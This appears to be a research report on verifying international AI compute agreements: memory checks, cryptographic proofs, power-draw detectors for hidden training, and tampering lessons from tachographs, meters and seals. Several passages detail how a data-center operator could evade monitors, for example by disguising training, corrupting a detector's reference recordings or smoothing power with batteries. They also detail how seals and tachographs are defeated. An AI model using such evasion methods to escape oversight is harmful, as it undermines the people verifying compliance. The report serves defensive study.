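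Memory checks could expose hidden jobs. The Verifier fills all the memory in a pod with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for the contents of random locations. If the Prover has kept a secret model in some of that memory, it must store part of the random data elsewhere, and fetching that part takes longer. Local memory responds in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds.

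For example, a 100-gigabyte model takes up 0.5 percent of a GB300 rack's 20 terabytes of HBM. About 600 random requests would give a 95 percent chance of hitting a location the model occupies. The check also erases whatever was in memory before. Cankaya's overview estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory, and hours if the Verifier also has to fill the solid-state drives.

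Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by response time. The engineering firm Amodo Design has done early experiments on wiping memory. A memory check also shows only what is in the pod at that moment, so a Prover could start a secret job afterward and delete it before the next check. The Verifier could look for such jobs by comparing the pod's capacity with the work accounted for in its records. A power meter might also show that supposedly idle chips were busy.

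### Cryptographic proofs instead of recomputation

The Prover would probably like the evaluation room least, because the Verifier's computers handle the Prover's model weights and customers' data there. A zero-knowledge proof could make the room unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation was correct, and the Verifier can check it without learning the secret inputs. The Prover commits to a set of weights and later proves that a particular reply came from them.

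Such proofs used to be very slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 2.5 tokens per second. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic announced a much faster prototype called FlashProve. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), it proves 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Part of the gain comes from the newer chip.

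*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the measured overhead is still 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for checking every reply, but acceptable for checking samples. The 10,800 daily checks in Cankaya's example, at 2,048 tokens each, would occupy about three H100s in a fleet of 200,000. With zkLLM and its smaller model, the same checks would need about 100 A100s.

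Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mainly discusses users who want to know that a reply came from the model they chose, not a cheaper substitute. It also mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. For that purpose, the Verifier would still need taps, memory checks and guards, because a proof covers only the reply it was made for.

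A proof used with a tap would also have to match the exact output the tap hashed. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, and according to Cankaya's overview, reproducing an accelerator's rounding inside a proof is an open problem.

### Plan A and the state of the work

The best-known plan that relies on taps and recomputation is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario for how the United States and China could slow AI development together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released it on July 9, 2026 (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*). The two countries would trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centers that the other side could inspect (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*). The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

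The remaining 1.5 percent is a larger gap than any of the sampling errors above. In a world with 10 million accelerators, 150,000 would be outside the licensed data centers, with no taps on their cables. Larsen says that covert projects need more research and that members of the team had different intuitions about them.

Amodo Design is building prototypes for the plan and has published a progress report that grades the engineering work still needed. According to a summary in *Fides*, an open-source test system, the report covers 17 areas of work: 4 active, 6 not started, 7 not on track and 1 uncertain. Those counts add up to 18, so at least one of the figures is wrong, but most of the work is late or hasn't begun.

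*Fides* implements the software side, including the hashing, random checks and a log that exposes later changes. In its demonstration, a simulated data center hides one training step in each batch of inference records. A single check has about a 46 percent chance of catching this, and the chance rises above 99.7 percent after ten batches. This supports the sampling arithmetic, but the demonstration uses synthetic records, with no real GPU or network traffic, and six of Amodo's areas involve physical work that software can't test.

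David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready yet. If states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. On this view, taps matter because they would let the data centers reopen.

### Whether to verify inference first

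Plan A would start by verifying inference and add training later. Inference is easier to verify because a pod can do it alone, so a tap on the pod's front-end link covers all its contact with the outside. A large training run joins many pods, so the Verifier would have to tap the much faster scale-out cables or treat the whole cluster as one unit. If an agreement bans training altogether, it may be enough to show that every known chip is running an approved model.

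In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that this work is useful but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to it. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue within agreed limits.

The disagreement is partly about which agreements states will sign. Tools that can verify only inference are most useful for a complete pause, and governments may refuse one if they expect AI to bring large economic or military gains. As with hash counts, reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because generating training data is a form of inference. Inference is still the sensible choice for a first pilot, since front-end taps are cheap and need no help from chipmakers. Work on verifying training should start before the pilot finishes, because taps for copper links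 would need chipmakers' help and at least a year of preparation.

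## Inferring the workload from power draw

A network tap records only the data that crosses its cable, so a secret job that stays inside a pod gives the Verifier nothing to recompute. The job still uses electricity, and a power meter may be able to distinguish training from inference and idling, though it can't identify the model. The Verifier can attach a meter without the chipmaker's help.

### The rhythm of a training step

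Training repeats a cycle in which the accelerator runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, and power draw dips during it. According to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, this dip is the most distinctive feature of training on a single chip.

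Large clusters add a deeper dip in power, because the accelerators slow down at every step to average their gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which this cycle lasts about one second. Computing fills 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, and power draw falls by about 30 percent while the chips exchange gradients. Every chip waits for the slowest one, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

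Inference has two phases. Reading the prompt keeps the arithmetic circuits busy and draws more power than writing the reply, which is limited mainly by memory speed. Servers add and remove requests at every step, so the phases of different requests overlap and the power draw has no steady rhythm. An idle chip draws a small, nearly constant current.

### Where to put the meter

To register a cycle, a meter has to take at least two readings during it. A single chip's power draw varies at up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a meter on the chip needs to take tens of thousands of readings per second. A building's meter only has to follow the much slower variation shared across the cluster.

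| Position | What a meter there can pick up | Readings per second | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | Average power, memory use, temperature | 1 | Tests on nine GPU types |
| Chip's power cable | Phases within a training step | About 40,000 | Tests on an H200 |
| Server board or rack | Combined draw of 2 to 72 chips | Perhaps 10 | No real test in these studies |
| Building | Shared rhythm of a large run | 2 | Simulation |

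In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a building meter worked well if it took at least two readings per second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Averaging each reading over a full second had nearly the same effect, because it blended the high-power and low-power parts of the cycle. An ordinary electricity meter that reports once a minute would therefore be too slow.

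The flexHEG project turned to power measurement early, but no accuracy figures appear to have been published for Petrie and Aarne's power sensor or for the 2024 demonstration unit, which Petrie and colleagues intended as a starting point for other researchers. The evidence on what power draw reveals therefore comes from later work.

### Learning what training looks like

The usual approach is to record examples of training and other work, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, at 10 million readings per second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Keeping only one reading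 in 256 made little difference to accuracy.

They then disguised training in four ways, by changing its pace or mixing it with inference. A classifier that had learned from three of the disguises caught at least 99 percent of training under the fourth, except when the fourth mixed inference with small updates. It then caught only 48 to 88 percent, but adding a separate test for the update's power dip raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a Prover would have to train much more slowly for even a partial chance of escaping notice.

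Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own counters instead of a coil. They took one reading per second in 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who had studied the previous version of the classifier, and detection rates for new disguises of that kind ranged from 43 to 87 percent. Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or better.

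Like Fleet Intelligence's readings, readings from these counters pass through software that the Prover controls. Rahman and Tajdari compared some readings with an external smart plug, but their method still assumes that the Prover can't tamper with the counters. A planned follow-up, described in Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, would use external sensors for this reason. Collecting detailed performance counters can also slow programs down. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that identified types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but made programs 13 to 54 times slower.

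A classifier can also fail on permitted work that was missing from its training examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new ones. The version trained on disguised workloads flagged every window of prompt reading as training, while the version trained without them completely missed one hidden training run. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would do in a data center whose work differs from its training examples.

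### Learning only what the operator may do

The alternative is to describe the permitted work and flag everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that an inspector review a chip's code to confirm that it is running inference, and measure its power draw at the same time. Later, the inspector would only need to check that the power draw still resembled this baseline. Kimpson found no earlier test of the idea with sensors outside the chip.

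Kimpson's experiment, published in November 2026, used one H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which also builds prototypes for Plan A. A clip-on coil measured the current about 200,000 times per second, for 23.4 hours across 62 runs. The AI workloads all used a small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson split the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers that capture the pattern of the current but not its strength.

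The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random values. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest and get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the detector only to recordings of idling, prompt reading and reply writing, and set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 percent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of idling and reply writing.

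Kimpson tried five ways to disguise training: alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing, adding padding and lowering the power limit. The detector was fitted without examples of these disguises, yet it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training. Kimpson measured most of these rates on the recordings used to develop the method, although the detector was not fitted to the training workloads in them.

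A separate day of recordings tested the detector as a continuous monitor. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows, which started one second apart. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all of them as found, including 47 that began when an alarm was already on. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

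The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The remaining time, less than half an hour, was inference, all of it writing replies. The result is therefore strong evidence that the monitor can find hidden training, but it gives little indication of how often a busy, honest operator would trigger an alarm.

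The gap between the scores of permitted and hidden work was also narrow. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, with nearly all below the threshold of 0.629. The hidden run that most resembled permitted work scored as low as 0.658. Kimpson did not test a Prover that adjusts its disguise to the detector, and such a Prover would try to close the gap.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during ordinary non-AI computing, and it also flagged a program that trained a model but discarded every update. The Verifier would have to follow up on each alarm, for example by recomputing a sample of the work declared for that period.

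### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector depends on its reference, which is a set of recordings of permitted work run on the Prover's own chip. If the inspectors leave a permitted workload out of the reference, the mistake is usually obvious. For example, when the reference contained only reply writing, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

The mistake can also go unnoticed. Kimpson next left idling out of the recordings used to train the detector, but kept it in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked unusual and scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training now scored below the threshold too, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have seen no sign of a fault.

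A Prover could cause the same failure deliberately by training a model while the inspectors record power draw. In Kimpson's tests, 18 windows of training (about a minute and a half) among the 340 used to set the detector's threshold were enough to hide the run that most resembled permitted work. Adding training to the recordings the detector learned from also hid some runs.

Inspectors therefore need to witness the recording and confirm what the chip is running. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29 percent of reply writing on other days. Afterward, they can run known training on the chip and check that the alarm goes off. This training has to be well disguised, because the monitor corrupted by those 18 windows still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training.

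This is manageable for one chip with three permitted workloads, but a cloud company runs many models under changing loads, and the reference has to include each kind of work. Kimpson didn't test whether a reference from one chip works on another. If every chip needed its own reference, witnessing the recordings would probably take more work than installing the coils.

### From one chip to 100,000

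If each of 100,000 GPUs had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because the rate comes from a single false alarm. If false alarms occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fleet is about 300 to 63,000 an hour. For chips running inference, Kimpson's upper bound is 6.3 false alarms per chip per hour, or 630,000 an hour for the fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would also raise many false alarms. Its false-positive rate is 3.06 percent, so if 100,000 chips were not training, about 3,000 of them would appear to be training at any moment.

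Combining alarms would help, because a large training run affects many chips at once. Inspectors could respond only when ten accelerators in a 72-chip rack raise alarms within the same minute. At the observed rate, a rack has about 0.14 false alarms a minute, so ten would practically never coincide. Even if the fleet had 63,000 false alarms an hour, ten would coincide in one of its 1,400 racks only about once every two months. At that higher rate, a threshold of five would be too low, because it would produce more than 90 false alerts an hour.

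This calculation assumes that the false alarms are independent, and many wouldn't be. A software update or a new model could change the current on every chip in the building at once. A rule that needs ten alarms would also miss a secret job on nine chips.

### One meter for the whole building

Installing fewer meters is another way to reduce false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a building with a single meter and a program that looks for the rhythm of a large training run. The program divides the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece, and finds the strongest one that changes only gradually. It allows for gradual change because a real run's rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down.

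When the operator didn't try to hide, the program found training in at least 96 percent of five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would still give about three false alarms a day, so the researchers combined the windows. They scored each window by how much it looked like training and multiplied the scores over the day. A window that looks more like training than 99 percent of honest ones scores about 5, while an ordinary window scores less than 1. The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which takes five windows in a row that score about 5. It gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

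Only one of the eight disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, often fooled the program. The strongest version hid 73 percent of the windows, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of these runs within a day. In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 percent. Nobody has measured the increase for a large model.

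These results come from simulated power data, and the researchers didn't check their model of inference against real measurements. In a real data center, bulk inference can also repeat in regular cycles, and so can a chip's own power management, which produced a rhythm of about 0.4 cycles per second on a single A100. In April 2026, Ansari warned that power draw alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gave false-positive rates. Later studies give some rates, but none for a working data center. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the Verifier would also have to work out which rhythm belonged to which run.

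### How much computing a meter can miss

The meter can also be used to estimate how much computing took place from the total energy consumed, but this works poorly because the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a 16-bit operation on A100s took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51 picojoules.

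Suppose declared 16-bit work fills 42 percent of a chip's capacity, and the Verifier has to accept a reading consistent with 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the work actually used only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the remaining energy could power hidden 8-bit work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. This total can exceed the chip's 16-bit capacity because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

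This is a worst case that no real program may reach. The most the researchers actually hid was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case would fall to 0.34 if the Verifier reran the declared work, measured its energy use and knew the chip's clock speed, but no deployable method provides the clock speed yet. Further assumptions about the hidden work lower the worst case to 0.059. An energy total is therefore weak evidence about a busy chip, though it could still expose a supposedly idle one that draws hundreds of watts.

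### Batteries, smoothing and dummy work

A battery between the building's meter and the accelerators could supply power during each burst of computing and recharge during each pause, so the meter would show a steady draw. This wouldn't slow training, although the battery would waste some energy and wear out. Data centers may install such equipment anyway, since power grids benefit from a steadier load, so its presence wouldn't prove that an operator was hiding its workload.

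Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. If the batteries are inside the racks, more meters are needed, closer to the chips. Partial smoothing is less of a threat. In the simulations, suppressing at least 90 percent of the signal near the training rhythm reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent per window.

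Dummy work is a worse disguise because it uses computing time. In the simulations, neither raising the power draw during pauses nor mixing in other work hid training from the building's meter. On a single chip, Kimpson's detector would flag dummy work as undeclared. The Prover may do better by declaring work so varied that almost any pattern looks normal. An agreement could prevent this by limiting how many kinds of work run on each monitored chip.

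A coil on the chip's own power cable avoids the effect of most batteries, but it is harder to install on new servers. The two accelerators on a GB200 board share their power connectors with a host processor, so a coil there would record the combined current of all three. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested a coil on more than one GPU. Kimpson's coil also missed the current that reaches the card through its server slot. The coil would also need a seal to stop the Prover from moving it to another cable.

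### What the meter reveals about trade secrets

A meter that can detect hidden training can also reveal information the Prover is entitled to keep private. Even at the building's meter, the rhythm of the power draw depends on the size of the model, the amount of data per step and how the developer divides the work among chips.

Faster measurements reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals such as magnetic fields, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes work to its experts. *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, which estimates training computation from power and utilization on a small device, cites work that extracted information about weights from power and heat. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (Arefin and Serwadda, 2024) describes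 a device that infers GPU activity from the power at a computer's external ports, so the sensor doesn't have to be on the GPU's own power cable. *HAWC-Leak* (2026) applies the same idea to encryption circuits and a small neural-network accelerator.

A slow meter limits how much information can leak. Two 16-bit readings per second amount to 32 bits per second, while Kimpson's coil produces 100,000 times as much. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this coarseness as an advantage in international agreements. A building meter is therefore the easiest sensor for a Prover to accept. If the parties used a faster sensor, they could process its readings in a sealed box inside the data center and release only the alarms. Both sides would then have to trust the box, as they would a guarantee processor.

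## The tampering record of sealed devices in vehicles, meters and gaming machines

A sealed power monitor would have to work for years in the Prover's building, and the Prover may have good reason to interfere with it. No AI agreement has yet tested such a device. But regulators have long required truck companies, convicted drunk drivers and casinos to keep enforcement devices on their own property, and utilities keep electricity meters on their customers' property. In each case, some of the hosts could gain by tampering.

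### Tachographs

EU law normally limits truck and bus drivers to nine hours of driving a day, and a tachograph records their hours. A cable connects its recording unit in the cab to a motion sensor at the gearbox, and an approved workshop seals the unit and the sensor after installation. Older models drew on a paper disc. Since May 2006, new vehicles have had a digital version that stores encrypted data in the unit and on the driver's personal smart card.

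A company that gets more hours out of each driver can undercut its rivals. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), staff account for 30 to 40 percent of a transport company's operating costs. In 2007 and 2008, inspectors made nine million roadside checks and found about 300,000 offences involving the recording equipment, or about 3 percent of the trucks checked. These offences included misuse, such as driving with someone else's card, as well as physical tampering. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20 percent of their checks.

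Neither rate comes from a random sample. Inspectors may prefer to stop trucks that look suspicious, which would raise the rates, but roadside checks also miss many offences, which lowers them. The Commission assumed that about 2 percent of all vehicles were breaking the tachograph rules at any time.

Roadside inspectors checked 3.56 million vehicles in 2021 and 2022 and found about 1.53 million offences of all kinds, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)405* (2024). Misuse and manipulation of tachographs made up 6 percent of them, up from 4 percent in the previous two years, according to the Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). That is about 2.6 such offences per 100 vehicles checked, compared with 1.3 before, though one vehicle can account for several offences. In the Netherlands, they made up 35 percent of all offences, perhaps because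 Dutch inspectors look harder for tampering.

Counting only manipulation gives a much lower rate. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) reports that European traffic police checked about 329,000 trucks and buses in one week and found 796 manipulated digital tachographs, or 0.24 percent. They found another 4,255 tachographs that drivers had not managed properly.

#### How drivers cheated

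Police organizations told the Commission that about 40 percent of tachograph fraud involved driver cards. Some drivers falsely reported a card lost to get a second one, or borrowed a colleague's. Another 30 percent or so involved false input to the motion sensor, often with a magnet. Encryption does little to prevent this, because the tachograph encrypts the false reading like any other. Other drivers bypass the device. In a German case reported by Trans.info, police and a specialist workshop found a hidden switch that made the tachograph record rest while the truck was moving.

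The seals were supposed to expose such changes, but the EU had set no minimum standard for them. The Commission found that some were fragile or easy to forge, and that anyone could buy fakes online. Inspectors were also unsure which parts needed a seal, so to avoid a fine, some owners put seals on parts that didn't need them.

The people who applied the seals were another weakness. By one estimate, about 30 percent of the workshops that serviced the old paper tachographs had been involved in fraud, and the authorities tried to keep them out of the digital system. But some transport companies owned the workshops that checked their trucks. Ordinary audits rarely caught a dishonest workshop. Dutch authorities had more success sending the nearest inspector, unannounced, just after a calibration to ask the workshop to repeat it.

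Delay also helped drivers escape detection. In France, police who stopped a suspicious truck at night sometimes had to wait until morning for a workshop to examine it, and the driver could remove the evidence in the meantime. Only 15 member states had laws that explicitly let officers immobilize such vehicles.

#### The smart tachograph

The EU responded with better sensors and more ways to cross-check them. Rules adopted in 2009 required greater resistance to magnets and a second, independent source of information about the vehicle's motion. The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles from June 2019 under European Commission rules, adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link. Officers can use the link to read data from passing trucks and decide which ones to stop, but they still have to inspect each truck they choose. According to Trans.info, inspectors working with the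 European Labour Authority have selected trucks this way instead of stopping them at random.

Police can also check a tachograph against the truck's other electronic systems. ITS International's *Slovenian police get smart with truckers* describes officers who read those systems' error logs. If a log contains an error caused by movement at a time when the tachograph recorded rest, one of the records must be wrong.

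Replacing the old devices took a long time. The EU's Joint Research Centre reported on the digital tachograph's weaknesses in 2010. According to the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023), the deadline for replacing tachographs in vehicles that cross borders was the end of 2024 for paper and early digital models and August 2025 for the first smart version. In 2021 and 2022, only 2 percent of the vehicles inspectors checked had a smart tachograph. Meanwhile, the number of officers trained to analyze digital tachographs fell from about 20,000 to 17,000 in two years, and the amount of equipment they had for this work fell by more than a third.

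The new sensors have also caused false accusations. Trans.info's *Lack of GNSS signal* reports that Italian authorities fined transport companies for tampering when the satellite signal had often only dropped out temporarily.

Drivers still tamper with tachographs. In November 2026, Greek police arrested a truck driver for using a magnet, according to Newpost.gr's *Συνελήφθη οδηγός φορτηγού στην Ελευσίνα για επέμβαση στον ταχογράφο* (2026). Later that month, Spanish police arrested two drivers over a tampered tachograph, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026). The Commission had already called the magnet trick well known in 2011. Individual arrests can't show whether the redesign has made tampering rarer.

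### Alcohol interlocks

An alcohol interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. US states require many convicted drunk drivers to have one. Unlike a tachograph, it blocks the forbidden act instead of recording it.

Interlocks work well while they are in the car. *Interlock data utilization*, a report by the US road safety agency NHTSA, cites two literature reviews which concluded that interlocks reduce repeat offences by two thirds. But the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that re-arrest rates return to their earlier level once the device is removed.

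The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Ignition Interlock Pilot Program Evaluation 2012* (2012) reports that only 56 percent of Washington State drivers who were supposed to have an ignition interlock had installed one, up from 33 percent under earlier laws. Among drivers with an interlock, 21 percent had tampered with it at least once, and those who did made an average of 11.6 attempts. The tampering rate appears to cover all the drivers in the evaluation who had a device, so it doesn't depend on whom an inspector chose to stop.

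These figures imply that only about 44 percent of the drivers had installed the device and were not found tampering with it. Some of them may have been driving another car, since about 8 percent of drivers with an interlock started their vehicle fewer than ten times a month. Nationwide, interlocks covered only about 20 percent of convicted drunk drivers in 2013.

States have mostly responded by changing the law rather than the device. Some now remove the interlock only after the driver has complied for a set period. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* describes research suggesting that this reduces repeat offences. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) says interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million starts over two decades. But the group, which graded each state's law (MADD,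 2026), says half of the states still have serious gaps in theirs.

### Diesel emission controls

Diesel trucks carry equipment that removes soot and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. These controls don't report to anyone, and usually no seal protects them, so they resemble verification hardware less than a tachograph does. But the law requires owners to keep them, and many owners think they harm the engine. One seller of removal kits told customers that "the best solution is deletion", as Wolfe and Tempus reported for the news organization FairWarning. Owners typically remove the controls when the truck is about three years old and they worry less about losing the warranty, according to Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant*.

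The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) that owners had disabled the emissions controls on about 550,000 large pickup trucks in a decade. That was about 15 percent of the trucks originally certified with such controls, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Over their lifetimes, the tampered trucks would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides.

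The estimate is based on cases the EPA already knew about from about five years of enforcement investigations, not on random checks of trucks, so the true number could be higher. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) says the report appears to be the first attempt anywhere to measure this kind of tampering. Regulators had therefore required the emissions equipment for years without knowing how much of it still worked.

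The agency mainly pursued the companies that made and sold removal kits. This is easier than finding each altered truck, and the sellers were not hard to find because they advertised.

Manufacturers have cheated on a similar scale. In the Volkswagen fraud, about half a million cars in the United States left the factory with software that deceived emissions tests, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution*. The EPA later accused the engine maker Cummins of putting illegal defeat devices on more than 600,000 Ram pickups. Cummins settled for $1.67 billion but denied misleading the testers, according to MotorBiscuit's *EPA claims Cummins deliberately defeated emissions testing*. Cummins may have affected more trucks than individual owners did in ten years of tampering.

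### Electricity meters

A smart meter reports a customer's electricity use to the utility, so nobody has to visit to read it. In 2009, a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate widespread power theft that seemed to involve its new smart meters. Krebs (2012), a journalist who covers computer crime, published details from the FBI's confidential alert.

The FBI believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were altering meters for cash and training others to do it. They charged $300 to $1,000 to alter a home's meter and about $3,000 for a business's, according to Utility Dive. Security Magazine reports that an altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75 percent. A household that normally paid $100 a month would recover that cost in 4 to 20 months.

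The alterations required physical access to the meter but little skill. *Smart Meter Hacks* (Schneier, 2012) reports the FBI's warning that people with moderate computer knowledge could probably do it with cheap tools and software that is easy to find online. The altered meters kept sending plausible readings, and because the utility read them remotely, no employee came to look at them. The utility found the problem by checking some meters on site, and about 10 percent of those had been altered. It is unclear whether it chose them at random. The FBI thought this one utility could lose as much as $400 million a year.

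The FBI expected such fraud to spread as more utilities installed smart meters. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* partly disagrees, arguing that digital meters will greatly reduce theft for most utilities because fewer people know how to alter them. Both could be right, since a more complicated device keeps out most amateurs, but someone who learns the method can use it on every meter of the same model or sell it.

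A utility can check its meters by comparing the electricity it sends to a neighborhood with the total that the meters there record. If the gap is large, the utility knows where to send inspectors, even if every meter looks normal.

### Gaming machines

A casino could profit from a slot machine that never pays its jackpot, and a player could profit from one that pays too often. Regulators therefore approve each machine's software. Inspectors can compare the program in a machine with the approved copy, and they also seal the parts that hold the program.

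Some slot machine owners cheated in the early years. Banning's *Carlin hotelman turns slot machine loser when he violates gambling law* describes a Nevada hotel owner who received a gambling license in August 1952. Three months later, the regulator found two machines on his premises with parts that blocked the jackpot.

The best-known later case involved Ronald Harris, who worked for years as an electronics technician in the Nevada Gaming Control Board laboratory that examined the machines. Harris altered chips to make the machines more likely to pay out, and accomplices collected the jackpots (Las Vegas Sun, *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*). The ring won money in Las Vegas, Reno and Lake Tahoe, and a judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison (Las Vegas Sun, *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*).

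Seals and software checks are weak protection against someone who helps to run the checks. In one gaming case, a single person in such a job defeated the controls on machines in several cities. The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex control board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999) credits Rex Carlson, who had managed the laboratory, with uncovering the fraud. The case does not show how common such tampering is.

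Access to a device can also expose its owner's secrets. From 2011, an employee of the Peppermill casino in Reno read data from slot machines at ten or more rival casinos, including the share of players' bets that each machine kept (GGB News' *Peppermill pays for slot spying*). The employee didn't have to alter the machines. A state would worry about losing secrets in the same way if foreign inspectors could connect to its servers.

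### Inspection seals

Seals like those on tachographs and meters also protect cargo, voting machines and nuclear material. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) explains that a seal only records that someone has opened a container. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and restoring or replacing it without the inspector noticing.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested how hard it is to defeat seals, and he later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added 198 seals to an earlier set. The total eventually reached 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19 percent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

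| Result for 244 seal designs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out an attack | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |

One person could achieve these times with low-tech methods. The times probably exclude devising and practicing the attack, which could take much longer. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. The correlation between cost and defeat time was only 0.10, and each extra dollar added about a quarter of a second.

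These are laboratory results, so they show how easily a skilled attacker could defeat a seal, not how often anyone has done so at a nuclear site. The Los Alamos National Laboratory team also pointed out that a seal is only one part of a security program, which doesn't necessarily fail when the seal does. Nuclear inspectors use cameras and count the material, so an attacker who opens a container still has to account for whatever is missing.

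*Anti-Evidence Seals*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes a different principle. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair or replace the seal. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information and destroys it when someone opens the seal. The attacker can't put the information back without knowing it. Certified cryptographic modules rely on the same idea when they erase their keys.

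### Which lessons apply to data centers

The measured rates vary widely, partly because inspectors collected them in such different ways:

| Device | Tampering found | How the cases were selected |
|---|---|---|
| EU tachographs, 2007–2008 | 3% of trucks, including misuse | Roadside checks, partly targeted |
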